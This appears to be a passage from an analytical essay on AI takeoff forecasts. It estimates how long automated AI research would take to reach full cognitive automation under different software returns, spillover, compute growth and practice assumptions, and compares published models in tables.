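These gaps range from about 1 to 2.3 orders of magnitude. By the formula, a company would cross them in 4.5 to 9 months if *r* were 1.2, and in 6 to 18 months if *r* were 0.7. If the gaps are roughly right, full cognitive automation should follow research automation fairly soon, even if *r* is low.

This conclusion doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Davidson estimated that human investment alone would raise effective compute by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year once companies can no longer devote a growing share of the world's chips to their largest training runs. At that pace, the widest of these gaps would take less than six years to close.

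The gap could be wider. Davidson counts about five orders of magnitude between training a model that thinks for ten seconds about each example and training one that thinks for a month. Suppose AI could learn research from short tasks but could learn to run a company only from very long ones. Crossing that gap would then take about 15 months with an *r* of 1.2 and more than five and a half years with an *r* of 0.7.

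Weak spillover widens the gap in the same way. If each gain in research skill improves other skills only half as much, on a logarithmic scale, the company needs twice as many orders of magnitude of software progress. A gap of two becomes four, which adds five months if *r* is 1.2 and two and a half years if it is 0.7. If other skills gain only a tenth as much, a gap of two becomes twenty. Davidson and Houlden think only 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of software progress remain, so research on the same chips could not close that gap.

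### The assumption in each model

The next table shows which part of each model contains the assumption that other skills will follow research skill. "Judgement" means the modellers chose the number without a directly relevant measurement.

| Model | Where the assumption sits | Value | Basis | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Lower automation thresholds for research than for other tasks | About 1 order of magnitude if tasks are evenly spaced | Judgement | Each extra order of magnitude adds about five months near the end |
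| GATE | One automation schedule for all tasks | No gap | Judgement | Users can't add a gap |
| *AI 2027* | Extra improvement needed after the superintelligent researcher | Half a jump, or about 2.25 orders of magnitude | Judgement, scaled by a survey of eight people | A gap six times as wide adds about a year |
| AI Futures Model | Number of jumps from the best human researcher to TED-AI | 1.6 to 2.3 orders of magnitude per jump | Judgement for the number of jumps; data on other skills for how fast AI crosses one | Can stretch takeoff beyond six and a half years |
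| Davidson and Houlden | Conversion of software gains into years of general AI progress | Software counts for half of recent progress | Recent trends, extended by assumption | Halving the share halves the progress at other tasks, but not the speed of the loop |
| METR's simpler model | None, because the model stops at research | — | — | — |
| Jones and Tonetti | One pace of automation for research and everything else | 1.7% or 4% of remaining tasks a year | ChatGPT's estimates of past automation | If people keep some essential tasks for good, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |
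| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Links between research sectors | All software research and 5% of other sectors' tasks automated at the start | Trends in AI progress, plus assumed starting shares | With tight bottlenecks, growth explodes only if automation keeps advancing |

Estimates of the gap between automating AI research and automating all tasks nearly always rest on judgement. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* says the case for Davidson's larger gap, between 20% and 100% of tasks, rests on "hand-wavy considerations", and he has more evidence for that gap than anybody has for the one between research and all tasks. The models with the most data either leave out the research-to-all-tasks gap or measure something else, such as how quickly machines took over tasks in the past.

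The gap has little effect in *AI 2027* because Kokotajlo and Lifland divide it by a very large multiplier, and in the Full Takeoff Model because chips, software and spending are all growing quickly by then. If progress is slower than either model assumes, the half jump or the single order of magnitude starts to matter.

### What if the returns fall?

The formula keeps *r* constant, which is probably its least realistic feature. In Davidson and Houlden's model, *r* falls to zero as software nears its limit.

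The effect is large. Suppose *r* starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero over 11 orders of magnitude, the middle of their range, while λ stays at 0.6. Then *r* drops below 1 within two orders of magnitude, and software progress starts to slow.

| Software gain needed | *r* stays at 1.2 | *r* falls from 1.2 to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 0.7 years | 0.7 years |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |
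| 6 orders of magnitude | 1.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 1.5 years | about 40 years |

If returns fall as software improves, the 1.8-year limit disappears, and the size of the gap starts to matter well before software reaches its ceiling. Falling returns make almost no difference for the narrow gaps in the published forecasts. But a gap of eight orders of magnitude takes longer to cross with an *r* that starts above 1 and falls than with a constant *r* of 0.7.

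The numbers at the bottom of the table depend heavily on the model's assumptions. With Davidson and Houlden's median λ of 0.3 and the same starting speed, six orders of magnitude take 2.9 years and eight take about eight years. They say the straight-line fall in *r* is a very specific assumption that could be too aggressive or too conservative. They still give about a 20% chance that an explosion would be faster than the *AI 2027* takeoff, which they roughly estimate fits ten years of progress into 13 months.

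Returns could start to fall before AI automates all of the research. Davidson and Houlden point out that if the first fully automated system speeds up progress thirtyfold, weaker systems may already have sped it up tenfold and used up the easiest improvements. Starting the formula with a high *r* would then overestimate how far the company gets.

Past data can't show what happens across a wide gap either. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden found in Epoch AI's data is about two orders of magnitude in three years, for reaching GPT-2's performance. Any forecast of a larger gain is an extrapolation from smaller ones.

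### What if the company gets more chips?

The formula also assumes a fixed stock of chips. If computation in the largest training runs kept growing by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, as it had before Davidson's report, the added computation would directly close part of any gap.

Getting more chips matters most when software progress is slow. With an *r* of 0.7, it cuts the time to cross six orders of magnitude from 8.4 years to about 3.5. With an *r* of 1.2, the time falls only from 1.4 years to 1.3 years, because the company crosses the gap before it gets many more chips. The shorter times include only the effect of larger training runs. More chips would also allow more experiments and more copies of the AI researchers, so the true times would be shorter still.

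Growing computing power also gets AI past the software ceiling. If the gap is eight orders of magnitude and software can supply only six, chips have to supply the other two, which would take a little over three years at the old growth rate. According to its announcement, the AI Futures Model puts less probability on very fast and very slow takeoffs than the *AI 2027* forecast did because it includes growth in computing power. In some of its simulations, the intelligence explosion fizzles out and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company gets more chips.

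A company can also use its chips to let a weaker system think for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times as large. He thinks this kind of trade could reduce the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. If *r* were 0.7, narrowing the gap from six orders of magnitude to four would cut the crossing time from 8.4 years to 3.6. But someone has to recognise the best answer, which is much easier for a maths problem than for a merger or a treaty, so longer thinking may help least with the skills that need the most training.

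### What if research gains stop carrying over?

Dividing the gap by a fixed rate of spillover assumes that every software improvement helps other skills by the same amount. Early improvements might be general, such as a better way of training any model, while later ones might make the AI better only at the company's own research.

Suppose the first order of magnitude of software gain improves other skills as much as it improves research, the second improves them half as much, the third a quarter as much, and so on. The total gain at other skills would then never exceed two orders of magnitude. A breadth gap of 2.3 orders of magnitude would never close, however fast the loop ran, even with an *r* of 3 and no ceiling on software.

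A company would notice its systems falling behind at law and could tell its automated researchers to work on law instead. So the spillover would probably not disappear. But progress at law would then depend on the researchers' access to resources such as case files, feedback from lawyers and chances to practise.

### What if the last skills need practice?

No term in the formula represents time spent with patients, clients or opposing counsel. A simple correction is to estimate separately how long AI would need to practise the other skills. If the AI can practise while the company improves the software, full cognitive automation takes as long as the slower of the two processes. If the AI can't start practising until the software is ready, it takes the sum of the two times.

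Suppose two years of practice on real work is enough and the company can run it alongside the research. With an *r* of 1.2, every crossing time in the first table is under two years, so the date depends only on practice, however wide the software gap is. With an *r* of 0.7 and a gap of six orders of magnitude, software takes 8.4 years, so the two years of practice add no delay. The need for practice delays the fastest forecasts the most.

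Copies of an AI can practise in parallel, which people can't do. A thousand copies could each handle a different lawsuit and pool what they learned, so AI might gain decades of courtroom experience in one year. But if a typical lawsuit takes two years to finish, the copies would still have to wait two years to find out which of their early decisions were mistakes.

Human caution could add time in the same way. Davidson and Houlden's scenario assumes that nobody pauses to understand new systems, make them safe or assess the legal risks. With an *r* of 1.2, a six-month pause would delay full cognitive automation more than widening the gap from two orders of magnitude to four would.
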